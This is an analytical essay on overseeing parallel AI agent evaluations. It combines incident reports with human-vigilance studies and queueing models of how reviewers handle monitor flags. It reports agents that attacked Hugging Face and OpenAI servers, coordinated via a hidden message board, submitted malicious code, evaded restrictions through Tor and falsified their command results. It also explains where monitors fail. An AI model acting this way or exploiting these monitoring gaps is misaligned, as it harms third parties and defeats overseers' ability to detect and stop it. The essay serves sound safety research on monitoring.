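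In July the weak step was flagging, as no alert led staff to the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they had mainly covered internal coding work, not research evaluations. The agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself triggered the July 19 alert, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its agents to the attack, although Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

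The July 19 response was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. Agents read 956 stored passwords and keys at 14:43 and took control of a machine the server ran on at 15:59. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Shutting down everything that used the same family of models took until July 23, and on July 29 OpenAI found and stopped one more, little-used copy.

Weak monitoring was partly a management decision, according to a September report in The New York Times. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to the report's opening, which is reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI says it is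 committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to the full article, republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026).

A release deadline gives a developer a reason both to run more tests at once and to spend less time monitoring them. Highly parallel evaluations could therefore have worse oversight even if the number of simultaneous runs did not itself make monitoring harder.

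### Three days and one hour at AISI

Almost all of AISI's three-day delay, from July 25 to 28, was in flagging the activity. General security monitoring eventually detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If the agent had not needed Tor, AISI might have noticed much later.

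The remaining steps were quick. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved, without waiting to learn which other runs had gone wrong. The team's later review found unsanctioned actions in ten runs, so stopping only the run behind the alert could have left others active.

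People outside AISI probably noticed the agent's behaviour before its own staff did. The member of the public warned about the malicious code early enough for the agent to reply before the shutdown. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so nobody yet knows how often its general monitoring failed to raise an alarm.

OpenAI took more than five times as long as AISI to stop runs after an alert. Its evaluation was also far larger, which could support the argument that more runs make oversight worse. Tracing the alert to its cause probably contributed to the delay. AISI's alert identified a particular test machine, while OpenAI's alert concerned accounts on a server that many workloads shared, and staff only later connected the alert to ExploitGym. If this explains the delay, shared infrastructure slowed the response, and giving each run its own accounts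 would help even with thousands of runs active.

Timing is another possible explanation. OpenAI's three alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, all fell on a weekend, and the last came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in California. AISI's came on a Tuesday morning. OpenAI may have had people on duty elsewhere, and neither organisation says how many staff were available. Two incidents are too few to separate the effects of evaluation size, shared accounts and time of day.

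In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says of the incidents at several organisations that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, calls AISI's experiment reasonable practice but says purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Their criticism fits AISI's case and OpenAI's in July, but not the June 27 case, when a tool raised an alert, people investigated it and the evaluation continued anyway.

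### How much there is to read

AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 590 hours, or 15 working weeks, to read them all. AISI instead combined automated scanning with expert reading.

The OpenAI investigation was much larger. The METR and Redwood investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, over three visits totalling six days. Reading a transcript of 3 million tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 150 hours, and reading 1,300 of that length would take about 100 working years.

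Analysis agents did most of METR's reading, and METR estimates that they used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 a transcript, which covers 12 searches of the full set for different kinds of behaviour and much follow-up work. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check closely.

The agents sometimes made serious errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's attempt to insert malicious code without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. METR's first search for deception missed that agents had falsified the results of some of their own commands. A search specifically for such falsification found it in at least 96 transcripts, but missed it in the transcript of the agent that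 had founded the message board.

People also made mistakes. The investigators thought the name of one of the main coordinating agents referred to a phase of a project until their third visit. They had weeks to think about a known incident, while on-call staff have to judge much less material in minutes or hours.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container had reset, and some ended too early. OpenAI and METR give different accounts of the falsified results. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received.

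The total amount to read depends on the volume of runs, but running them concurrently makes it arrive faster. Suppose each run produces 3 million tokens over three days, or about 520 words a minute. Keeping up with even one run would take two people reading without a break, and keeping up with 3,000 active runs would take more than 6,000. Live oversight of such runs therefore relies on automated flags even when only one is active.

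Models can handle this load much more easily. The 3,000 runs would produce about 2 million tokens a minute, and by METR's third visit its analysis agents had permission to process 400 million. A live monitor would need some of that extra capacity to reread earlier material for context. The harder limit is the number of flags that people can investigate properly.

### Were the overseers stretched too thin?

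These incidents provide little support for the premise that more active runs dilute people's attention and so make oversight slower or worse.

OpenAI staff noticed the message board in May and traced the June alert to the evaluation behind it. However, they misjudged how serious it was and did not properly pass on what they knew. Overwork could cause such mistakes, but so could unclear authority, deadline pressure or the belief that attack-like behaviour is normal in a cyber evaluation.

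Neither report on the OpenAI incident shows whether staff were overloaded. OpenAI does not say how many people were on call, how many other alerts they handled or how long alerts waited, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation process. An alert log with waiting times could help settle the question, especially if it showed that responders dismissed more genuine incidents on days with more active runs.

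AISI's experience also weighs against dilution as the main explanation. It had only 122 runs in total, but still had a three-day delay because it had no live monitor for the evaluation. It would also have lacked a monitor if it had run fewer agents at once.

### Patterns across runs

A large number of runs can also hide a pattern from reviewers who are alert and have time to read. An agent that creates an oddly named folder on a package server may seem to be exploring or making a mistake. If 50 agents create such folders and use the names to reply to one another, they are coordinating. A reviewer who sees only one of the runs could judge it sensibly and still miss the coordination.

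Individual-run monitoring examines each transcript separately, while cross-run monitoring compares runs or watches the services they share. Individual-run monitoring would probably have caught much of OpenAI's incident, because the agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about finding a message board or attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's auto-review system uses a second model to check an agent's riskier actions one at a time. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

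OpenAI also says the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its detection after learning what the agents had done, so the incident is an easier test than a new kind of misbehaviour would be. The alert would also have helped only if staff had taken it more seriously than the one on June 27.

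METR's work shows that once someone has found a channel shared between runs, checking which other runs used it can reveal many whose own actions look less suspicious. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later searched for transcripts that mentioned the message board's location and found about 1,200, which brought coverage to a little over 90%. The two searches aren't a fair comparison of monitoring methods, because OpenAI may not have meant the first to be complete and the second required knowing where the board was.

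In another case, agents were testing a risky way to falsify their command results when one of them warned the others to stop. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. The cluster suggested a common cause, though each transcript alone might have looked like an ordinary crash.

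A monitor can keep counts like this while the runs are in progress, without reading the full transcripts. Suppose that in any hour one run in 1,000 creates an unexplained folder on a shared server for reasons specific to that run. With 10,000 active runs, the monitor should expect about ten such folders an hour. If the runs act independently, the chance of seeing 50 or more in an hour is far below one in a billion. Doubling the number of runs only doubles the work of counting, whereas it roughly quadruples the work of comparing every run with every other.

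To make such comparisons, evaluators need a log of when each action happened. The transcripts METR received gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so its analysis agents had to estimate when actions happened from moments when an agent happened to check the time. In tests, half of these estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

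The logs also have to be stored where the agents can't access them. By July 19, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to the server that held the message board, and METR could not rule out that they had altered or deleted some entries before OpenAI copied them on July 20.

A sudden rise in similar behaviour can happen because agents are communicating or because they share an impossible task. Someone would still have to read a few of the runs to find out whether to cut a connection between agents or fix the task.

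## What studies of human inspectors show

Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge a monitor's flags less accurately when more runs are active at once. The closest evidence comes from studies of radar operators, airport screeners, radiologists and others who look for rare problems in mostly harmless material.

People often use "fatigue" to describe four separate effects found in studies of human inspectors. Inspectors may detect less as a watch goes on, miss targets that rarely appear, ignore repeated alerts, or judge a case differently because of the cases before it. Parallel evaluation makes only some of these effects worse.

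### Nine real incidents among 209 flags

Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 runs, and an incident occurs in 10 of them. The monitor flags 90% of the runs with incidents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive 9 true flags and about 200 false ones, so only about 4.3% of the flags are real.

Most flags are false because there are 999 harmless runs for every bad one. Catching all the bad runs would add only one true flag, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would leave about 29 flags, nearly a third of them real.

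These rates are assumptions, and real monitors vary. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared AI scanners with human graders. Most scanners broadly agreed with the graders, but one that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for tool failures could barely tell flawed transcripts from sound ones.

Reading the flags takes time. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, 247 paid annotators read 300 transcripts, spending 10 to 40 minutes on each transcript. At that pace, reading 209 flags would take 35 to 139 hours. Transcripts as long as those from OpenAI's incident would take far longer.

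The annotators also often disagreed. When two people answered the same yes-or-no questions about a transcript, their answers matched 68% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.27. So two reviewers may reach different conclusions even if both carefully read the right transcript.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. To study the problem, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran an experiment, published in 1948, in which Royal Air Force observers spent two hours watching a clock-like hand that moved in regular steps and reported when it jumped two steps at once. They noticed fewer jumps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that a phone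 call, a half-hour break or telling observers how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that, on average, people became clearly worse at telling targets from other events, with an effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later argued that this apparent loss of ability can come from how researchers calculate it. People who simply become more reluctant to report anything should make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. But if they hardly make any false alarms to begin with, only their detections can fall, which looks like a loss of ability. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think it goes too far to reject the loss in every kind of task.

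Radiology provides contrary evidence from real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) draws on a randomised trial of more than a million women in England, whose main results appeared in 2016. Two experts read each woman's mammograms. In the intervention group, the second expert read the batch in the opposite order, so that any decline in vigilance would affect different women. The change did not improve cancer detection.

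The trial's batches were short, with a median of 35 women, and a decline might take longer to appear. The 2024 analysis therefore followed experts through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. They still found the same share of cancers and recalled fewer women for further tests, down from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, however, the rate of detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, and the rate of false alarms fell by about 19%.

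One likely reason radiologists hold up better than Mackworth's observers is that a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the radiologist wants, whereas a jump of the clock hand is over in a moment. Reading a flagged transcript is more like reading a mammogram, while watching live network traffic scroll past is more like Mackworth's test, so the case for short shifts is stronger for live monitoring.

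Running evaluations in parallel shortens a live watch, which should help the person watching, but it also makes events arrive faster. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance showed little sign of declining over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but did decline at a high rate. An hour of watching 1,000 runs could therefore be harder than an hour of watching ten.

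### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a shift. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same problem in radiologists and US airport screeners, so training does not remove it.

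One explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. A reviewer who has dismissed 20 false flags in a row might skim the next one for the same reason.

In the example above, the monitor raises the share of bad runs from 0.1% of all runs to 4.3% of those a person reads, but bad runs are still rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when the target rate is 10% or lower. If reviewers missed 30% of the nine true flags, the monitor and reviewers together would catch about six of the ten incidents.

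That 30% is only a guess when applied to transcripts. A flag can mark the suspicious passage, and an agent that writes openly about attacking another company is easier to spot than a knife in an X-ray image, though one that hides what it is doing may be harder.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for this problem, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was giving people occasional bursts of images with many targets and telling them how they had done, but this also led to more false alarms.

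Evaluators could try something similar by planting staged incidents among the flags and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. In the example, 13 planted transcripts would raise the share of flagged transcripts that contain an incident, real or staged, from 4.3% to about 10%. Raising it to 50% would take 191 and nearly double the amount reviewers have to read.

A second reader may be a better use of time than planted test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases were no better than having two people screen each image. If two readers work independently and each recognises 70% of the true flags, at least one of them will recognise 91%, but both will recognise only 49%. A second reader therefore helps if one reader's concern is enough to trigger action, and does harm if both have to agree.

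Concurrency doesn't directly affect any of this. If incidents are equally common on every schedule, about 4.3% of flags mark real incidents, whether the runs take an hour or a year.

### Repeated alerts

Hospitals have a lot of experience with software that raises too many alarms. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted around a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug warnings.

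Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. Clinicians also did not generally tire of new reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of the six new reminders tracked. That reminder was about flu vaccination, and acceptance probably fell because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere.

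This roughly parallels the difference between concurrency and volume, since the number of alerts in one visit mattered but the amount of work over the year didn't. The researchers compared clinicians instead of changing how many alerts each one received, so this isn't proof. They also couldn't check which dismissals were mistakes. Clinicians often have good reasons to ignore a reminder, and some of the reminders in a complicated visit may not matter much.

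Other hospital evidence supports this. In a study by Slight and colleagues, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and dismissed more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, which summarises the study, warns that it relied partly on nurses' own reports. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, found 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. The review also reported that some staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

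Agent evaluations are likely to produce repeated alerts because they run the same task many times. If a monitor misclassifies a harmless step as an attack, it may flag every run of that task. With 50 flagged runs in parallel, the reviewer gets 50 nearly identical false alarms at about the same time.

An early mistake can also carry over to later alerts. When clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its repeats for that patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Many of those repeat dismissals may be reasonable, since a reminder that doesn't apply to a patient now probably won't apply a few months later. But if reviewers wrongly decide that a port sweep is part of the test, as OpenAI's responders may have done in June, they will probably dismiss the next similar alert too.

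Software could group similar flags into one item and show how many runs the item covers. It should not delete the repeats, because 50 agents doing the same odd thing may be coordinating.

### The order of cases

An inspector's standards can also shift from one case to the next. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor compliance. They also became more lenient during the day, citing 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, the fifth inspection of the day would produce about 12% fewer citations than the first. Inspections that might run past the end of a shift produced 5.1% fewer citations.

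A more famous study of judges is harder to interpret. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied later that year that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to win parole, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that part of the pattern could arise if judges avoid starting long cases just before a break, because favourable rulings take longer. Tiredness or hunger may still have had some effect, but probably less than the original figures suggest.

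Flags usually don't come in random order either. If software shows the most alarming ones first, reviewers will dismiss more flags later in the shift even if their standards never change. To measure a real change in standards, an evaluator could copy the mammography trial's design and give two reviewers the same flags in opposite orders.

The size of the effect on safety is also uncertain. A restaurant inspector records many small violations and may let a few go, while someone reviewing an agent's attack on another company makes one large decision. The order in which reviewers see cases probably matters most for borderline flags.

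### People reviewing AI agents

Recent studies suggest that people overseeing AI agents can miss a great deal even when watching only one. The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command. During sessions with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

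An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human approval of each command would have raised that only to 89.6%, because the testers caught six commands that the classifier allowed.

Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. The drop during long sessions could come from tiredness, repetition or the long run of safe commands beforehand. Someone reviewing flags also has more reason to be suspicious than someone approving routine commands. Still, the 5% figure is low enough that evaluators should be wary of any plan in which one person approves hundreds of actions.

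People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This may be because plans need more changes, not because users read them more carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

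Reviewers' behavior also changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals.

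A laboratory study avoids this uncertainty because the researchers knew where the errors were. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks did not catch. They fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 79% of the failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to close a flag. Time spent was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others.

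A recent failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The restaurant inspectors were similarly stricter after a bad kitchen. A reviewer who sees 22 false flags for every true one might lose the alertness that follows a real incident well before the next one.

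Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a new display of an agent's work and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

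In an earlier part of the same research, 12 people supervised three agent tasks at once, which is closer to a parallel evaluation. On the hardest task, comparing the cost of aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. But nobody supervised the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the errors may have had little to do with divided attention.

### Peak load and total load

Flags, like transcripts, arrive faster when runs overlap, though the total stays the same. Suppose each of the 10,000 runs lasts an hour and each flag takes 25 minutes to read, the middle of the annotators' range:

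| Schedule | Time running | Flags, on average | Total reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 417 days | One every two days | 87 hours |
| Ten waves of 1,000 | 10 hours, plus checks | 21 per wave | 87 hours |
| All at once | 1 hour | 209 in that hour | 87 hours |

If all the evaluations run at once, it would take 87 people to finish the reading within an hour. With only five, each would have about 42 flags waiting and strong reason to hurry. The results on clinical reminders and baggage screening suggest that their judgement would suffer under these conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can develop unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

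The slowest schedule requires someone to be available for nearly 14 months, and a true flag arrives only about once every 46 days, so reviewers would get little practice and almost no feedback. If the evaluations ran in waves, one person could read the 21 flags from each wave in about nine hours, see which were real, and use that experience in the next wave.

Adding reviewers can keep each person's load constant as more evaluations run at once, without adding to the total reading hours. But each reviewer then sees a smaller share of the evidence, which makes coordination between runs harder to notice. Sending all flags from the same task or server to one reviewer would help, and that reviewer could handle duplicates together.

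## Queues for human review

Flags wait in a queue until a reviewer opens them. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates how long each flag waits. An evaluator can have enough reviewers for a day's flags and still leave most of them unread for hours if they all arrive together.

### From arrival rate to waiting time

Suppose three reviewers share one list of flags, and each takes ten minutes on average to read one. The service rate, μ, is the number of flags one reviewer can clear in an hour, here 6. With *c* = 3 reviewers, capacity is *c*μ = 18 flags an hour. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of new flags an hour. Utilisation, ρ = λ/(*c*μ), is the share of their time that reviewers spend reading.

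At 15 flags an hour, utilisation is 15/18, or 83%. The reviewers can keep up, but flags still wait because they arrive irregularly. Sometimes five come within a few minutes, and at other times a reviewer has nothing to read and can't save the idle minutes for later.

The Erlang C formula, which comes from the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges, gives the probability that a new flag finds every reviewer busy. Let *a* = λ/μ, the average number of reviewers at work. For three reviewers,

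P(wait) = *B*/(1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *B*), where *B* = (*a*³/6)/(1 − ρ).

At 15 flags an hour, *a* is 15/6 = 2.5, and *B* is (15.625/6)/(1/6) = 15.625. The probability of waiting is therefore 15.625/(1 + 2.5 + 3.125 + 15.625), or 70%. Dividing it by the spare capacity gives the mean wait over all flags:

mean wait = P(wait)/(*c*μ − λ) = 0.702/(18 − 15) = 0.234 hours, or 14 minutes.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for building legal obligations into agent software, uses the same model for requests that agents send to human operators.

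The average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait (Little's law), so here an average of 15 × 0.234 = 3.5 flags are waiting. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals, as Little (2011) explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*.

| Flags an hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Flags waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | 44% | 4 minutes | 0.9 |
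| 15 | 83% | 70% | 14 minutes | 3.5 |
| 17 | 94% | 90% | 54 minutes | 15.2 |

Going from 15 to 17 flags an hour adds 13% to the work but nearly quadruples the wait. At 18 or more flags an hour, the average wait keeps growing.

If each active run produces a flag once every 20 hours on average, 300 runs produce 15 flags an hour and 340 produce 17. Adding those 40 runs to an evaluation that was working well could delay human responses more than the evaluator expects. The share of flags that wait longer than half an hour, OpenAI's current target for notifying staff, rises from about 16% with 300 runs to 54% with 340.

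The Erlang C formula assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, that reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short and a few long), and that reviewers take flags in order without changing pace. It also assumes that the queue has been running long enough for the average wait to settle. A queue that starts empty takes hours to reach that average at 15 flags an hour, and days at 17.

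### When 360 flags arrive together

Now suppose 360 flags arrive at once, a case the Erlang formula doesn't cover. The reviewers open three flags immediately and the other 357 at a rate of 18 an hour. The last flag waits 357/18 = 19.8 hours, and the average wait is about half that, or 9.9 hours.

If the same 360 flags arrive over 24 hours, the rate is 360/24 = 15 an hour, and the mean wait is about 14 minutes. Reading the flags takes 60 hours of work on either schedule. Spreading them out requires three people on duty for the full 24 hours, or 72 staff hours, so the wait is much shorter but 12 of those hours are idle.

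The delay from the burst is longer in practice because three people can't read for 20 hours straight. If they work eight-hour days, they clear 144 flags a day and open the last one on the third day, about 52 hours after it arrived.

Suppose that 18 of the 360 flags (5%) mark real incidents, and that each bad run continues until someone has read its flag. When the flags are spread out, a bad run continues for about 24 minutes on average, 14 while the flag waits and 10 while someone reads it. In the burst, it continues for about 10 hours. Across all 18 incidents, that adds up to about 7 hours of continued misbehaviour when the flags are spread out and about 180 hours in the burst.

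Halting the whole evaluation after one confirmed incident removes most of the harm from a long queue. If 18 of 360 flags are real and the queue is in random order, the first real one is on average 19th in line, since (360 + 1)/(18 + 1) = 19. Reviewers would finish reading it after about an hour. If they fail to recognise 30% of real incidents, they would first recognise one after about an hour and a half.

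If the runs last an hour, reviewers can open only about 21 of the 360 flags before all the runs end. Reviewing the rest can still help evaluators correct the results, but it can't stop runs that have already ended.

### When reviewers change pace

Reviewers facing 360 flags will probably not keep spending ten minutes on each, and reading faster may be the best policy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models someone who diagnoses a stream of customers with imperfect tests. Each further test improves the diagnosis but makes the other customers wait longer. The best policy is to keep testing while the diagnosis is uncertain enough and, under certain conditions, to accept more uncertainty as the queue grows. It sometimes requires giving a diagnosis that the test results contradict.

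A reviewer might test a flag by reading another part of the transcript or checking a server log. With an empty queue, the reviewer might keep testing until the chance of a real incident is below 1%, but close the same flag at 5% when hundreds are waiting. That can be the right decision for the queue as a whole, but the reviewer will miss more real incidents.

People don't seem to make this trade-off well. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested a model of this kind in a laboratory. Participants stopped investigating too soon when the queue was short and they could easily have checked more, and carried on too long when it was busy. They were less accurate and caused more congestion than they would have under the best policy. Evaluators might therefore do better to set reading times for quiet and busy periods in advance than to let each reviewer decide.

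Whether hurrying helps depends on how many more incidents it causes reviewers to miss. Suppose they recognise 90% of real incidents when they spend ten minutes on each flag, and each one they miss continues for 36 hours. In the burst, incidents then last 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 36 = 12.6 hours on average. Reading twice as fast halves the delay to about 5 hours, but if reviewers then recognise only 60% of incidents, the average rises to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 36 = 17.4 hours. Hurrying shortens the average only if they still recognise more than about 75%.

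*The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) uses records of about 17,000 patient transports and 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients at one US hospital. Transporters worked about 3% faster when load rose by 20%, but slowed down after several hours of unusually heavy work. The surgery unit discharged patients sooner when it was full, but patients stayed longer after a busy week.

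Deaths in the surgery unit were linked more to sustained overwork than to momentary load. When occupancy had been 10 percentage points above normal over the previous week, a patient's risk of dying in hospital was about 2.2 percentage points higher, against an average risk of 6.8%. Load during the patient's own stay had no statistically significant effect. This is a correlation from one hospital, and surgery differs from reading transcripts. Still, it suggests that reviewers may cope with a busy afternoon but not with weeks at 94% utilisation.

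Sending reviewers fewer flags can also improve safety, at least in theory. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a set number of cases, then becomes less reliable with each further one. When that number was 50, the reviewer let through 39% of the dangerous actions if sent all 125 test actions, but 22% of them if sent only the riskiest 72% of actions. The benefit follows from the decline Turan assumed, and nobody has measured where that decline begins for people reviewing agents.

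Even if accuracy stays constant, uneven reading times lengthen the queue. Suppose 95% of flags take 5 minutes each and the other 5%, the serious ones, take 105. The average is still 10 minutes, but at 15 flags an hour the mean wait is about 40 minutes instead of 14, by a standard approximation, because flags pile up behind each long investigation. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a similar effect in office work, where AI help can reduce the average human time per task but lengthen the average wait, because a few tasks come back for correction. Reading times for agent transcripts could be even more uneven, since some transcripts from OpenAI's incident would take a person weeks to read.

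### Which flag to read first

If reviewers can't read every flag quickly, they can start with the most serious. Suppose a monitor marks 10% of flags as urgent, and a reviewer who finishes one flag takes an urgent one next if any are waiting. When 17 flags arrive an hour, urgent flags wait about 3 minutes instead of 54, and the others wait about 59. The total waiting time stays the same. When 15 arrive an hour, the wait for urgent flags falls by less, from 14 minutes to under 3.

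*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses a queueing model to study software that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's list. It finds that the software saves the most time when the department is busy and short-staffed. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examines 11,252 scans for blood clots in the lungs, taken before and after a hospital introduced such software. During working hours, the turnaround time for reports on scans that showed a clot fell by 22 minutes, from 69 to 47. There was no clear gain on nights and weekends, when scans arrived less often.

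In the burst, the 36 urgent flags would wait 52 minutes on average, and the other 324 nearly 11 hours. If the monitor marks 12 of the 18 real incidents as urgent, the average wait for a real incident falls from 9.9 hours to 4.2. But the six it ranks too low wait longer than they would without ranking. Incidents in which an agent hides its actions are likely to be among them, so reviewers should still pick some flags at random from the back of the list.

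Prioritizing flags also stops working if too many get priority. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models several triage programs feeding one reading list, where time saved for one group of patients can mean a delay for another. Evaluation teams sharing reviewers would have the same problem if each could label its own flags urgent, so someone has to apply one scale to all the flags.

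### Sharing reviewers and keeping some free

Sharing reviewers can shorten waits without adding staff. Suppose three evaluations each produce 5 flags an hour, and each has its own reviewer. With one reviewer, the chance that a flag has to wait equals the utilisation, 5/6, so the mean wait is (5/6)/(6 − 5) = 0.83 hours, or 50 minutes. If the three reviewers share one list, as in the original example, the mean wait is 14 minutes. Sharing helps because no reviewer sits idle while flags wait for someone else.

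The gain from sharing reviewers shrinks quickly if they are slower with unfamiliar evaluations. If sharing adds one minute to the review of each flag, the wait rises from 14 minutes to 37. If it adds two, capacity falls to 15 flags an hour, the same as the arrival rate, and the queue never reaches a stable length. Reviewers therefore need some training on every evaluation they cover.

A shared list also means that a burst of flags from one evaluation can delay review of the others. If one evaluation produces 360 flags at once, the next incident in another evaluation waits 20 hours for review, compared with 50 minutes if the evaluations had separate reviewers. An evaluator can keep most of the benefit of sharing by limiting how much of the list one evaluation can occupy, or by reserving one reviewer for the other evaluations.

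Spare capacity is the other remedy. A fourth reviewer makes a large difference to ordinary fluctuations, but a much smaller one to the burst:

| Mean wait | Three reviewers | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
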